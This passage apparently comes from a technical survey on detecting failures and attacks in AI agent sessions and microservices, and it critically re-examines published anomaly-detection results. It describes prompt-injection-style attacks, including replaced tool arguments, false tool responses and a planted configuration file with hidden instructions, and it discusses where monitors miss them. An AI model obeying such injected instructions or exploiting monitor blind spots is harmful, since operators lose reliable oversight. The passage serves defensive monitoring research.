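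*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a program that compares an agent's statements with receipts for its tool calls. Recall was about 97% on 250 benchmark traces and 96% on 60 traces from live tests with injected faults, but the false positive rate rose from 10% to 38% (13 of the 34 healthy live traces). Although the live sample is small, the increase suggests that benchmark results can underestimate false alarms in use.

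A claim can match its source and still be wrong. The refund agent's message to the customer and the search agent's inflated count would both pass this rule, because each matched the tool's reply. Statements about missing evidence need a different check. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, an agent said a case was still pending partly because the marketing agent had not issued its record, but none of the four messages in that run had gone to the marketing agent. A rule could require every complaint about a missing reply to match an earlier request.

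### Limits and upkeep

Rules detect only the failures that someone thought to specify, so a session that passes every rule may still contain a failure. The double refund passes the order, repetition and claim-support rules, and only reconciliation exposes it. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that the same execution can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another.

This limitation is less severe for rules about results than for rules about causes. The person who wrote the reconciliation rule didn't need to anticipate a retry with a new idempotency key. The same rule detects a double refund if the model calls the tool twice, if a queue delivers a request twice, or if the agent crashes after the payment and restarts. It also detects a reported refund that never happened. A rule that checked for changed keys would miss most of these.

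Reconciliation misses errors that appear identically in both records. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, its log and the ledger can show the same customer, amount and time. Finding that error requires a third record, such as the original request.

Rules must also be updated when tools change. Suppose the shop renames `create_refund` to `issue_refund` but leaves the old name in its rules. The loop that starts from refund calls would find nothing to check and would stop raising alarms. The loop that starts from the ledger would report every new refund as having no matching call. Those false alarms would make the mistake obvious, which is a good reason to compare the records in both directions. An order rule with an outdated list of external tools would skip the new tools, and no second check would expose the mistake.

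Kaptein and colleagues recommend keeping a version history of policies and running each new policy without blocking anything at first, so that engineers can examine its alarms on real sessions. Counting how many cases each rule checks also helps. If a rule that normally checks 10,000 refunds a day suddenly checks none, the absence of alarms means only that the rule has stopped working.

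## Models that combine logs, metrics and traces in distributed services

Instead of relying on written rules, a model can learn from past records how a healthy system behaves across several signals, and flag departures from that behavior. Most studies that measure how well these models perform use microservices. Researchers inject faults, such as an overloaded processor or a dropped connection, into a running system and count how many the model detects.

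### From raw records to a score

A model that combines logs, metrics and traces needs all three as numbers on one timeline. Metrics already arrive at fixed intervals, but logs and traces don't, so the software divides time into equal steps and summarizes the data in each step.

For logs, the usual first step is a parser such as Drain, which separates the fixed words of a message from the values that change. The refund agent's log line would become something like this:

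```
refund issued order=<*> amount=<*> currency=<*>
```

Engineers call this pattern a template. The software can count how often each template occurs in a step, or convert the template's words into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of messages with similar meanings. For traces, it typically calculates statistics such as the mean, median and spread of the response times of the calls in each step.

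Many models build a graph whose nodes are services and whose edges are the calls between them. This lets a model relate a slow database to the web server that waits for it.

Finally, the model scores each window, a run of consecutive steps. Unsupervised models usually learn to predict the next step or to reproduce the window they were given. The score is the size of the error,

*s* = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖²,

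where *x* is the observed data and *x̂* is the model's version of it.

### Early fusion, late fusion and attention

Let *x*ₘ, *x*ₗ and *x*ₜ be the vectors for metrics, logs and traces in one window. Early fusion joins them end to end and calculates a single score:

*s* = *f*([*x*ₘ; *x*ₗ; *x*ₜ])

Because *f* receives all the signals at once, it can learn how they relate. For example, it can learn that high processor load is normal while the log shows a backup running.

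Late fusion judges each signal separately and then merges the verdicts, each of which is 0 or 1. The any-of rule and the majority vote are both forms of late fusion (∨ means "or"):

any-of: *ŷ* = *ŷ*ₘ ∨ *ŷ*ₗ ∨ *ŷ*ₜ

vote: *ŷ* = 1 if *ŷ*ₘ + *ŷ*ₗ + *ŷ*ₜ ≥ 2

If each detector sees only its own signal, late fusion can't learn that the backup explains the load.

Attention lets the model decide which parts of one signal to compare with which parts of another. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection for Software Systems via Semi-supervised Cross-modal Attention*, used this formula in their model Hades:

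Fuse(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = tanh([softmax(*Q W*ₛ *K*ᵀ) *V*; *Q*] *W*ₐ)

Here *Q* has one row for each log event, and *K* and *V* each have one row of metrics for each time step. The product *Q W*ₛ *K*ᵀ gives every pair of log event and time step a matching score, and softmax converts each event's scores into weights that add up to 1. If an event matches three time steps with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. The model averages the metric rows using these weights, then attaches the original log event to the result. It learns the matrices *W*ₛ and *W*ₐ in training. Hades also runs the calculation with the roles of logs and metrics reversed.

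### AnoFusion and Hades

AnoFusion, the 2023 model by Zhao and colleagues, uses early fusion. It treats each metric, each count of a log type and each response-time statistic as a node in a graph. The weight of an edge is the mutual information between the two series it connects, which measures how strongly they depend on each other. Neural network layers then learn which links matter, and another layer predicts the values of the series for the next minute. The model standardizes the prediction error of each series and uses the largest as its score, so a large error in one series can trigger an alarm.

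AnoFusion's F1 score was 0.857 on GAIA, the CloudWise dataset, and 0.922 on the commercial bank's system. The best single-signal detectors reached 0.644 and 0.597. When the researchers removed the layer that weights the links, AnoFusion's F1 fell to 0.615 and 0.700. On GAIA, it then did worse than a detector that used only logs, even though it still had all three signals. The paper doesn't test AnoFusion with one signal removed, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

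For Hades, Lee and colleagues ran 19 kinds of job on a small cluster with Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets, and injected 21 types of fault for a minute each. Only 3.6% of the abnormal windows looked abnormal in the logs. More of them looked abnormal in the metrics, but 8.9% of the metric segments that the annotators labelled abnormal came from periods without a fault. In some cases, only the logs distinguished a fault from normal behaviour. When a storage process died, for example, its metrics fell to zero, as they do when a job finishes normally, but the logs contained an error.

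Hades reached an F1 of 0.864 on Spark, and 0.975 and 0.960 on two Huawei Cloud services. The best single-signal detector, which used metrics, scored 0.784, 0.898 and 0.883. On average, Hades had about 11 points more precision and 4 points more recall, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The two models also differ in design and training, so adding logs may not account for all of the improvement.

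The annotators labelled a Spark window as abnormal only if its logs or metrics differed visibly from those of a healthy run. This is reasonable for faults that the system absorbed without harm, but a failure that left both signals looking normal would also count as healthy, so the test includes only failures visible in at least one of them.

### LLMMAD

Tang and colleagues argue that many fusion models aim for a single representation of the whole system, which can understate an anomaly that appears mainly in one signal. For example, a burst of login errors may barely change a combined vector if the metrics and traces look healthy. Their model, LLMMAD, combines the signals to make its predictions but evaluates each one separately.

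LLMMAD converts each second of data into three vectors, one each for metrics, logs and traces, and interleaves them in time order. It feeds this sequence to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The researchers replaced GPT-2's word inputs and outputs with their own numerical layers, so it doesn't read the logs as text. They left its original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones. Three output layers then predict the next second's metrics, logs and traces, and LLMMAD applies the any-of rule to the three prediction errors.

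LLMMAD predicts the next second of data because a model trained to reproduce its input may learn to copy it. Such a model would copy anomalies as accurately as healthy data and never produce a large error. When the researchers had LLMMAD reproduce the current second instead, F1 fell by 4 to 9 points.

Two of the three test datasets come from demonstration applications, SocialNetwork (SN, 12 instances, 2.7 hours) and TrainTicket (TT, 27 instances, 21 hours). Their injected faults are processor overload, network delay and packet loss. The third, MSDS, covers about three hours of a five-instance cloud system built on OpenStack, with container restarts, faults in service interfaces and disrupted network agents. Each cell gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets:

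| Model | Signals | SN | TT | MSDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogAnomaly | logs | 0.713 (0.751, 0.678) | 0.692 (0.612, 0.796) | 0.648 (0.615, 0.684) |
| TraceAnomaly | traces | 0.531 (0.601, 0.476) | 0.647 (0.687, 0.611) | 0.677 (0.641, 0.718) |
| AnomalyTransformer | metrics | 0.740 (0.876, 0.640) | 0.709 (0.828, 0.621) | 0.740 (0.755, 0.725) |
| SCWarn | metrics, logs | 0.784 (0.748, 0.823) | 0.762 (0.801, 0.726) | 0.755 (0.719, 0.794) |
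| DeepTraLog | logs, traces | 0.806 (0.821, 0.791) | 0.755 (0.768, 0.742) | 0.792 (0.784, 0.801) |
| Triple | all three | 0.872 (0.883, 0.861) | 0.816 (0.829, 0.804) | 0.848 (0.838, 0.859) |
| FUSION | all three | 0.898 (0.879, 0.897) | 0.893 (0.855, 0.935) | 0.876 (0.852, 0.901) |
| LLMMAD | all three | 0.929 (0.921, 0.938) | 0.907 (0.887, 0.928) | 0.885 (0.871, 0.899) |

LLMMAD has the best F1 on every dataset, though FUSION's recall is slightly higher on TT and MSDS. FUSION's reported F1 on SN must be a mistake, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. The correct value is 0.888, which widens LLMMAD's lead there from 3 points to 4.

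The ablations, in which the researchers removed signals from LLMMAD, are more informative about fusion than the comparison with other models, because the rest of the design stays the same. The table gives F1:

| Signals used by LLMMAD | SN | TT | MSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.885 |
| Without metrics | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| Without logs | 0.864 | 0.822 | 0.847 |
| Without traces | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.853 |
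| Metrics only | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.758 |

Removing any one signal lowers the score on every dataset, by between 3 and 12 points. The other two single-signal versions scored between 0.635 and 0.728, but the paper gives both rows the same label, so it is unclear which used logs and which used traces.

Metrics and traces matter about equally on TT, although Tang and colleagues conclude that metrics matter most on all three datasets. In their reported results, removing traces lowers the TT score slightly more than removing metrics does. But the reported score without metrics is wrong, since its precision and recall give 0.784, and correcting it makes the two drops about equal.

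On SN, removing any one of the three signals also lowers precision, from 92% to between 79% and 86%. This is a little surprising, because if each signal only contributed its own alarms, removing one would also remove some false alarms. The signals may help the model predict one another, although the threshold may also have changed between versions.

The paper doesn't directly test its objection to fused features. It compares the any-of rule with a majority vote, which lowered F1 by 10 to 19 points, but not with a single combined score from the same model. FUSION uses the fused approach, but it differs from LLMMAD in too many other ways to isolate the effect of fusion.

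### CMT-AD

Wang and colleagues' model, CMT-AD, addresses a similar problem by giving more weight to whichever signal is clearer at the time. It uses only metrics and logs because collecting traces requires advance instrumentation and more computing power.

The model assigns each window to three clusters, which stand for normal, abnormal and transitional states. The assignment is soft, so a window can belong 90% to one cluster and 5% to each of the others. Confidence in a signal is

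*c* = 1 − *H*(*q*) / log 3,

where *q* is the list of shares and *H* is its entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. Shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give a confidence of 0.64, and shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.14. If the first set came from the logs and the second from the metrics, the logs would get a weight of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.14), or about 82%, in the combined representation. In a login failure from GAIA, the weight of the logs rose from about 0.49 to 0.63 as error messages appeared.

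This measure shows how clearly a window fits a cluster, but not whether the cluster is the right one. If a failure does not affect the metrics, they may fit the normal cluster very clearly and receive a high weight.

Wang and colleagues tested CMT-AD on GAIA, on the Spark data from Hades, and on Stack, a set of OpenStack recordings with about 80 normal samples for every abnormal one. Each cell again gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets:

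| Model | Signals | GAIA | Spark | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTANT | metrics | 0.671 (0.679, 0.664) | 0.742 (0.671, 0.830) | 0.800 (0.785, 0.816) |
| DeepSysLog | logs | 0.816 (0.785, 0.850) | 0.597 (0.486, 0.773) | 0.866 (0.845, 0.889) |
| SCWarn | both | 0.553 (0.482, 0.651) | 0.329 (0.289, 0.382) | 0.397 (0.446, 0.350) |
| UAC-AD | both | 0.951 (0.955, 0.947) | 0.891 (0.892, 0.890) | 0.939 (0.885, 1.000) |
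| KANAD | both | 0.927 (0.920, 0.935) | 0.907 (0.886, 0.929) | 0.958 (0.936, 0.980) |
| CMT-AD without logs | metrics | 0.747 (0.670, 0.799) | 0.787 (0.700, 0.899) | 0.836 (0.828, 0.845) |
| CMT-AD without metrics | logs | 0.816 (0.776, 0.861) | 0.563 (0.525, 0.608) | 0.863 (0.836, 0.891) |
| CMT-AD | both | 0.975 (0.969, 0.982) | 0.911 (0.891, 0.933) | 0.967 (0.949, 0.985) |

The table omits three weaker single-signal detectors. CMT-AD's F1 is only 0.004 higher than KANAD's on Spark and 0.009 higher on Stack. Those two leads could be chance, because CMT-AD's F1 varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

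The gain from a second signal is much larger. The full model scores 16 points higher than the better of its single-signal versions on GAIA, 12 points higher on Spark and 10 points higher on Stack. When the researchers replaced the confidence weights with a plain average of the two signals, F1 fell by only 1 to 2 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having both signals and a model that can use them, and little comes from the confidence weighting named in the paper's title.

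Whether logs or metrics are more useful depends on the system. On Spark, metrics alone beat logs alone by 22 points, while on GAIA logs did better. Data from only one system would mislead an operator about which signal to drop.

### Simpler models

Adding a signal doesn't guarantee better detection. SCWarn, a model from 2021, combines metrics and logs by simply joining their features. It beat the single-signal detectors on all three datasets tested by Tang and colleagues, but in the six tests by Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, the best single-signal detector beat it every time. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, SCWarn's F1 of 0.447 on GAIA was below that of all five single-signal detectors, but on the bank's system it beat them all. The best fusion model in each of these four papers did outperform every single-signal baseline, but it was also the model the paper introduced.

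Gao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Are GNNs Actually Effective for Multimodal Fault Diagnosis in Microservice Systems?*, tested whether the graph of services is necessary. In three published models, they replaced the part that analyses the graph with a small ordinary neural network that receives the joined features of all services, and kept the rest. For fault detection, the simple version reached an F1 of 96.7% on SN, compared with 92.1% for the original graph model, and 90.8% compared with 90.7% on TT. It also roughly matched or beat the graph models at locating faults on five datasets.

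This result is good evidence against the graph component but not against fusion, because the simple network still receives metrics, logs and traces. Gao and colleagues suggest that data preparation already captures most of what the graph would add. They also note that the systems are small, with at most 46 instances, so a graph might help more in a larger one.

Studies of root-cause analysis, which looks for the cause of a known failure, give mixed results on whether more signals help. In *MicroRCA-Agent* (2025), a system that uses language models scored 42.78 with metrics alone, 51.27 with metrics and logs, and 50.71 with metrics, logs and traces. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) reports that, on three datasets, methods using several signals consistently located the cause better than methods using one. In *A Multi-Dataset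 Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), 98.2% of the 661 checkpoints rely on metrics, though the other signals help establish how the affected components are connected. A third signal may add little to a good pair. However, these results concern diagnosis, so they don't show how many failures a detector would miss without the third signal.

### Problems with the tests

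The choice of injected faults affects which signal appears most useful. Processor overload raises a metric by definition, and network delay lengthens the response times in traces. As expected, LLMMAD's performance on SN and TT drops more without metrics or traces than without logs. Login failures, which are common in GAIA, make logs appear more useful. The papers mostly inject single faults of a few known types, but a real incident may involve several faults or one that nobody anticipated.

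The test data also contain far more failures than normal operation would. For SN and TT, Tang and colleagues trained LLMMAD on the normal periods and took their validation and test data only from the anomalous ones. They used the validation data to choose the alarm threshold, so that step needed labelled failures even though training didn't. The precision figures don't measure how many alarms LLMMAD would raise during weeks of normal operation.

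Wang and colleagues tested CMT-AD with different proportions of failures. They kept the trained model and 10,000 normal samples fixed and increased the abnormal samples from 10% to 40%. The number of false alarms on those normal samples should have stayed the same, so precision should have risen. Instead it stayed at about 97%, which implies that false alarms at least quadrupled. The labelling rule may have labelled the clusters differently, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

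Overlapping windows can make a test too easy. If a window covers 20 steps and moves forward one step at a time, neighbouring windows share 19 steps. Randomly splitting the windows into training and test data would put near-copies of many test windows into the training data. Gao and colleagues found that an earlier model's way of splitting windows risked this leak, and they corrected it. Lee and colleagues avoided it by training on the first 70% of the data and testing on the last 30%.

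Point adjustment can also inflate scores. This scoring method counts every step of a failure as detected if the detector flags at least one. This is partly justified because an operator needs only one alarm per failure, but false alarms still count one step at a time, so the method favours detectors that raise alarms often.

Suppose a 6,000-second recording contains ten 60-second failures, and a detector flags 5% of all seconds at random. Without adjustment, it finds about 30 of the 600 failure seconds and raises about 270 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.07. With adjustment, every second of a failure counts as found if the detector flags at least one of them. The chance of this for a given failure is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, so the detector gets credit for about 572 failure seconds with the same 270 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.79.

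Zhao and colleagues evaluate continuous failure segments instead of single points to reduce the effect of labelling errors. AnoFusion's scores may therefore benefit from a similar effect, but the paper doesn't report single-point scores, which would show how much. The definitions in the Hades and CMT-AD papers count individual windows or samples, and Tang and colleagues don't mention an adjustment. F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the scoring rules match.

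### What carries over to agents

The most transferable finding is that a model can use several signals together to predict each one and still judge each signal separately. The ablations are also useful to copy, because only removing one signal at a time shows whether that signal is worth collecting.

The idea of normal behaviour transfers less well to AI agents. A web shop handles thousands of similar requests an hour along mostly fixed paths, so a model can learn what a typical minute looks like. An agent may take five steps on one task and fifty on the next, choosing their order as it goes. A window covering a whole session would suit it better than one covering twenty seconds.

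The refund that went out twice would also be hard for these models to detect. The log parser replaces the order number and the amount with placeholders, so neither reaches the model. The models align records by time rather than by identifier. Even if the shop added the payment ledger as a fourth signal, the model would receive only the number of refunds recorded each minute. At 2,000 requests an hour, the duplicate would raise that minute's count from about 33 to 34.

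## Detectors tested on AI agent traces

Detectors built for agents usually judge a whole session at once, and researchers have tested few of them. The survey of agent log analysis by Wang and colleagues lists nine studies on detecting abnormal sessions and sixteen on finding the cause of a known failure. The reported detection results range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers produced and labelled the failures and which sessions they held back for testing.

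### Counting steps and calls

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained detectors on traces alone. They recorded OpenTelemetry traces from two multi-agent systems, one that answers stock-market questions and one that researches and writes documents. They varied the question, the language model and the quality of the system prompt but injected no faults, so any failures arose on their own. They extracted 16 features from each trace, covering token use, response times, prompts, the model version, and the number and order of calls.

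A session counted as a failure if its path differed from the one an expert had specified for that question, if any agent or tool ran more than once, or if a span recorded an error. By this definition, 62% of the stock-market sessions failed.

The best detector was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It found 425 of the 438 failures in the stock-market test data, a recall of 97.0%, with a precision of 99.8%. The 98% highlighted in the paper is accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly. On the writing system, recall was 98.8% and precision 93.4%.

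The paper doesn't give false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. XGBoost raised one false alarm among about 271 healthy stock-market sessions (0.4%) and six among 49 healthy writing sessions (12%). Both rates are rough because the counts are so small, and the true value of the first could easily be 2%. A second detector, SVDD, learned only from healthy sessions and flagged whatever fell outside their usual range. It had almost the same recall as XGBoost, but its false positive rates were higher, at about 3% for stock-market sessions and 24% for writing sessions.

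These scores partly measure how well a model can relearn the labelling rule. Anyone can check whether a tool ran twice by comparing the number of steps with the number of different steps, and both numbers are among the features that mattered most to the detectors. The rule is also very strict. An agent that correctly looks up the prices of two companies with the same tool has failed by this definition. The rule found cycles in 1,484 of 4,725 stock-market sessions, or 31%. George and colleagues, who put 525 questions to a similar system, labelled only 3.6% of their sessions as bad cycles. The language models may account for some of that difference, but the definition probably accounts for most of it. (Pathak and colleagues give their total as 4,275, but 525 questions, three prompts and three models make 4,725, which is also the sum of their two classes.)

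Another concern is that the same questions may appear in both the training and test data. The researchers used 70% of the sessions for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all sessions from a question in the same set. Each question produced nine sessions. If the sessions were split at random, the chance that a test session shared its question with at least one training session is 1 − 0.3⁸, or more than 99.9%.

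SVDD also missed all 13 stock-market failures that XGBoost missed. Missed failures typically followed a short wrong path with no repeated calls or errors, so their features resembled those of healthy runs. Of the failures in this data, these are the closest to a silent chain.

### Metadata, content and shared tasks

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much shared tasks can inflate a detector's score. The failures it studies are caused deliberately, by an attacker who replaces an argument of a tool call, such as a file path, or makes a tool return a false answer. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 healthy and 3,797 attacked sessions in which agents call tools through MCP. Its 80 tasks involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search.

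Zavrak described each call in two ways. The metadata consists of the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments. The content consists of two embeddings, one of the arguments and one of the response, which a small sentence encoder produces. The table gives AUROC for the same type of neural network under two ways of splitting the data:

| Information | Random split | No shared tasks |
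|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A random split divides the sessions without regard to their task. Because RAS-Eval has about 55 sessions per task, nearly every test session then comes from a task that also appears in the training data. If almost all the training sessions for one calendar task were attacked, a model could learn to flag that task's combination of tools and score well on its remaining sessions without learning anything about attacks. A task-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all of a task's sessions in the same set. Here, 70% of the tasks were used for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, and 20% for testing.

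Metadata alone was therefore a weak signal on new tasks, though the AUROC of 0.640 is uncertain because it comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106. Zavrak attributes the weakness to the attacks, most of which change what the calls contain but not which tools are chosen. The loops that Pathak and colleagues looked for change the number of calls, so metadata can show them. OpenTelemetry leaves out arguments and results by default, so operators who keep that setting are better placed to detect these loops than most of the attacks Zavrak tested.

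A test on familiar tasks is informative for an agent that only handles refunds, because it will get the same tasks again. A general assistant constantly gets new tasks, so only the task-disjoint figure applies to it.

Zavrak also tested whether the structure of a session helps detection. He represented each session as a graph with tool calls as nodes. Edges link consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. The best graph network, GraphSAGE, reached an AUROC of 0.917, while a plain neural network that ignored the edges reached 0.896. XGBoost did better than both, at 0.975, although it received only the average and maximum of each session's embeddings, which contain no information about order.

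At the default threshold, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacks (recall) and wrongly flagged 7.1% of healthy sessions (false positive rate). A random forest caught 96.6% of attacks but wrongly flagged 19.1% of healthy sessions. Its AUROC of 0.974 was practically the same as XGBoost's, so part of the difference comes from where the threshold fell. GraphSAGE was worse than XGBoost on both measures, with a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 10.7%.

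Results were much weaker on ATBench, a set of about 1,000 short sessions with subtler attacks. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.758 there, with a recall of 64.3% and a false positive rate of 27.4%. ATBench has no repeated tasks, so Zavrak split it at random while keeping the same proportion of attacks in each part.

Detection also depended on how much the text changed. In one run on RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, 82% of those that altered only responses, and 37% of those that altered only arguments. A different file path barely changes the embedding of a whole call, and a refund of £800 instead of £80 would probably change it just as little. The refund that went out twice would be even harder to detect, because every argument and response the agent handled was normal.

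A more serious weakness of the RAS-Eval results is that the healthy sessions came from eight language models, but every attacked session came from one of them, glm-4-flash. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing how that model writes. If each model had contributed an eighth of the healthy sessions, a program that recognized glm-4-flash perfectly but didn't check for attacks would have a recall of 100%, a false positive rate of 12.5% and an AUROC of about 0.94. It would do as well as most of the detectors in the study. A task-disjoint split doesn't fix this, because glm-4-flash ran the attacked sessions in every task.

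Zavrak checked for this by training a classifier to pick out glm-4-flash among the healthy sessions. The classifier did no better than chance, but it used only metadata, and the strong results rely on content. Zavrak acknowledges that the content may reveal which model produced a session, and that RAS-Eval has too few healthy glm-4-flash sessions for a fair comparison within that model. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase from 0.64 to about 0.9 comes from detecting attacks.

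An earlier detector did far worse on false alarms. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) deals with attacks made up of harmless-looking steps, for example when one agent queries a database, a second compresses the result and a third uploads it. It uses attack traces that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated from templates. According to Zavrak, the detector flagged 66.7% of benign data. Zavrak doesn't say how many benign cases that covers, and a rate of two in three could come from very few. If the figure is right, the likely reason is that the healthy examples in training didn't resemble real healthy sessions.

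### Learning the usual order of calls

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) learned rules from healthy sessions instead of training a classifier on labelled failures. Their program reads only tool-call records from a gateway, which include the inputs, outputs and order of the calls.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It always records the symptoms before analysing them. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological distress, it may then consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis learns from past sessions which tools follow one another and which can be called in either order. It also splits each session into short units, one for each department. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that knee or arm pain led to orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks first that the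 units in a new session have occurred before, and then that their conditions hold. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

The researchers built a dataset with this agent and a second one that files purchase requests. Each agent has 1,300 healthy and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions follow an order that never occurs in healthy ones. The other half follow an order that does occur in healthy sessions, but a small change to the request or to a tool's response makes the content inconsistent.

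With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 96.7% on the hospital agent, and 93.3% and 93.0% on the purchasing agent. The paper gives no false positive rates. Its figures are consistent with a test set of 300 healthy and 300 abnormal sessions per agent, which would imply false positive rates of about 3% on the hospital agent and 7% on the purchasing agent. On the same assumption, the rate on the hospital agent would be 36% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

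Both agents follow a fixed workflow, which suits this method. An agent that plans its own steps will often put them in a new but healthy order, which the first check would flag. The method also needs clean training data. New sessions can add to the relations it has learned but never remove one, so an attack among the "healthy" sessions would become part of the normal pattern.

Liu and colleagues also ran the system at a technology company while an internal team attacked one of the company's agents. The system caught 132 of 140 planted disturbances, such as a configuration file with hidden instructions that made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. Liu and colleagues report this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no count of false alarms for this test.

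### Failures that nobody planted

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures that arose without injected faults or attacks. Their agents served simulated airline or shop customers on τ-bench, a widely used test of tool-using agents. A run succeeded if the database ended in the right state, regardless of what the agent had told the customer. The labels were therefore based on the effects of the tool calls, while the detectors used only data from the agent's side.

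The main agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and only 64 of its 660 runs succeeded. It usually stopped early and politely handed the customer to a human. These runs contain no loops and often no errors.

The detector learned what successful runs look like and scored each new run by its distance from them. It needed no labelled failures. Naagarajan and Streif compared it with simpler methods, including their own version of the cycle detector by George and colleagues:

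| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text of the agent's messages | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The model's internal states | 0.787 |

The internal states are the numbers the model computes just before each action. They were the best single signal here, but only someone who runs the model can record them, so a company that calls a commercial model over the internet can't use them. The repetition detector was limited because only 27% of the failed runs repeated a tool call or a transition between tools.

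The text signal used the same sentence encoder as Zavrak's detectors but was barely better than guessing on these runs. It had scored 0.805 on an earlier, smaller set in which GPT-4o played the customer. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with an open model and kept the agent's settings, the score fell to 0.547. A text detector's result can therefore depend on which model plays the customer, which is a reason for caution about any test with simulated users.

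The smaller set, with 165 runs, is the only one for which the researchers had internal states, text and tool errors together, so it allows a comparison between single signals and fusion. The fused score adds the three with equal weight. The table shows recall at three false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Internal states | Text | All three fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 49% | 58% |
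| 10% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| 20% | 67% | 79% | 71% |

Fusion helped at the strictest setting, made no real difference at a 10% false positive rate, and did worse than text alone at 20%. This is expected from a plain sum when one signal is more informative than the others. The comparison is rough because the set contains only 21 successful runs, so a 5% false positive rate corresponds to a single run. The researchers also set the thresholds on successful runs from the same set, so the rates are targets, not measurements on new data.

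Some of these failures were detectable partly because a tool had returned an error. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only runs without tool errors, the score for the internal signal fell to 0.624. The score for the text signal fell to 0.582, which is consistent with guessing.

Stronger agents may fail differently from the small model, which had just stopped in most of its failures. Only 11% of its failures contained a step that made success impossible. In a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 took such a step in 63% of its failures on shop tasks and 87% on telecoms support tasks. A detector tuned to agents that stop may therefore be of little use for agents that take wrong actions.

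### Language models that read traces

Operators often use a second language model to judge whether a session succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif gave each full transcript to Mistral-Small-24B, which labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to failure gave an AUROC of 0.433, no better than chance. They used one model and one prompt, but cite a broader test on the newer benchmark in which none of the combinations of five judges and five prompts exceeded 0.65.

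Language models did much better on the hospital agent. Without the rules that TraceAegis had learned, DeepSeek-V3 found 78% of the abnormal sessions and flagged about 5% of the healthy ones. This is probably because the tool-call record shows errors such as a referral from foot pain to the wrong department. On τ-bench, the result depended on the state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one. A better model can't make up for missing records. Naagarajan and Streif note that a judge with the task specification and access to the database would be solving a different problem that takes more resources. Joining the records is meant to solve that problem.

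Long traces also make failures harder to detect, because the evidence may be one line among hundreds. MAStitch splits a multi-agent system's trace by agent, judges each part, and combines those judgements with the context of the whole run. LumiMAS detects deviations from learned normal behaviour and explains them. Both aim to locate the part of the session that went wrong. The survey by Wang and colleagues compares how such systems work, but not how well they detect failures.

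*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generates checks from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the session so far. For example, if an agent reports that a shop has 11 T-shirts available, one check recounts them in the tool's response. AgentRx gives a language model the failed checks with their evidence, and the model identifies the first step from which the agent never recovered.

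Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 sessions that had already failed, so their results say nothing about false alarms. The table shows how often the judge named the right step, alone and in AgentRx's best setting:

| Test set | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Nine mixed task types | 10 | 52% | 62% |
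| Flash, cloud incidents | 3 | 80% | 83% |

The high scores on Flash mostly reflect its short sessions, since a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time. The best setting on Flash used a checklist of failure types without the failed checks. The best settings differ between test sets, and the researchers chose them using the same data they report results on, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. In its cheaper mode, AgentRx cost $0.18 per session, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

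The failed checks can also mislead the judge. In one web session, the agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the missing file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that stopped the agent much later, at step 51, and left a clear record. In a silent chain like this one, the earliest error is the hardest to see because it leaves no such record.

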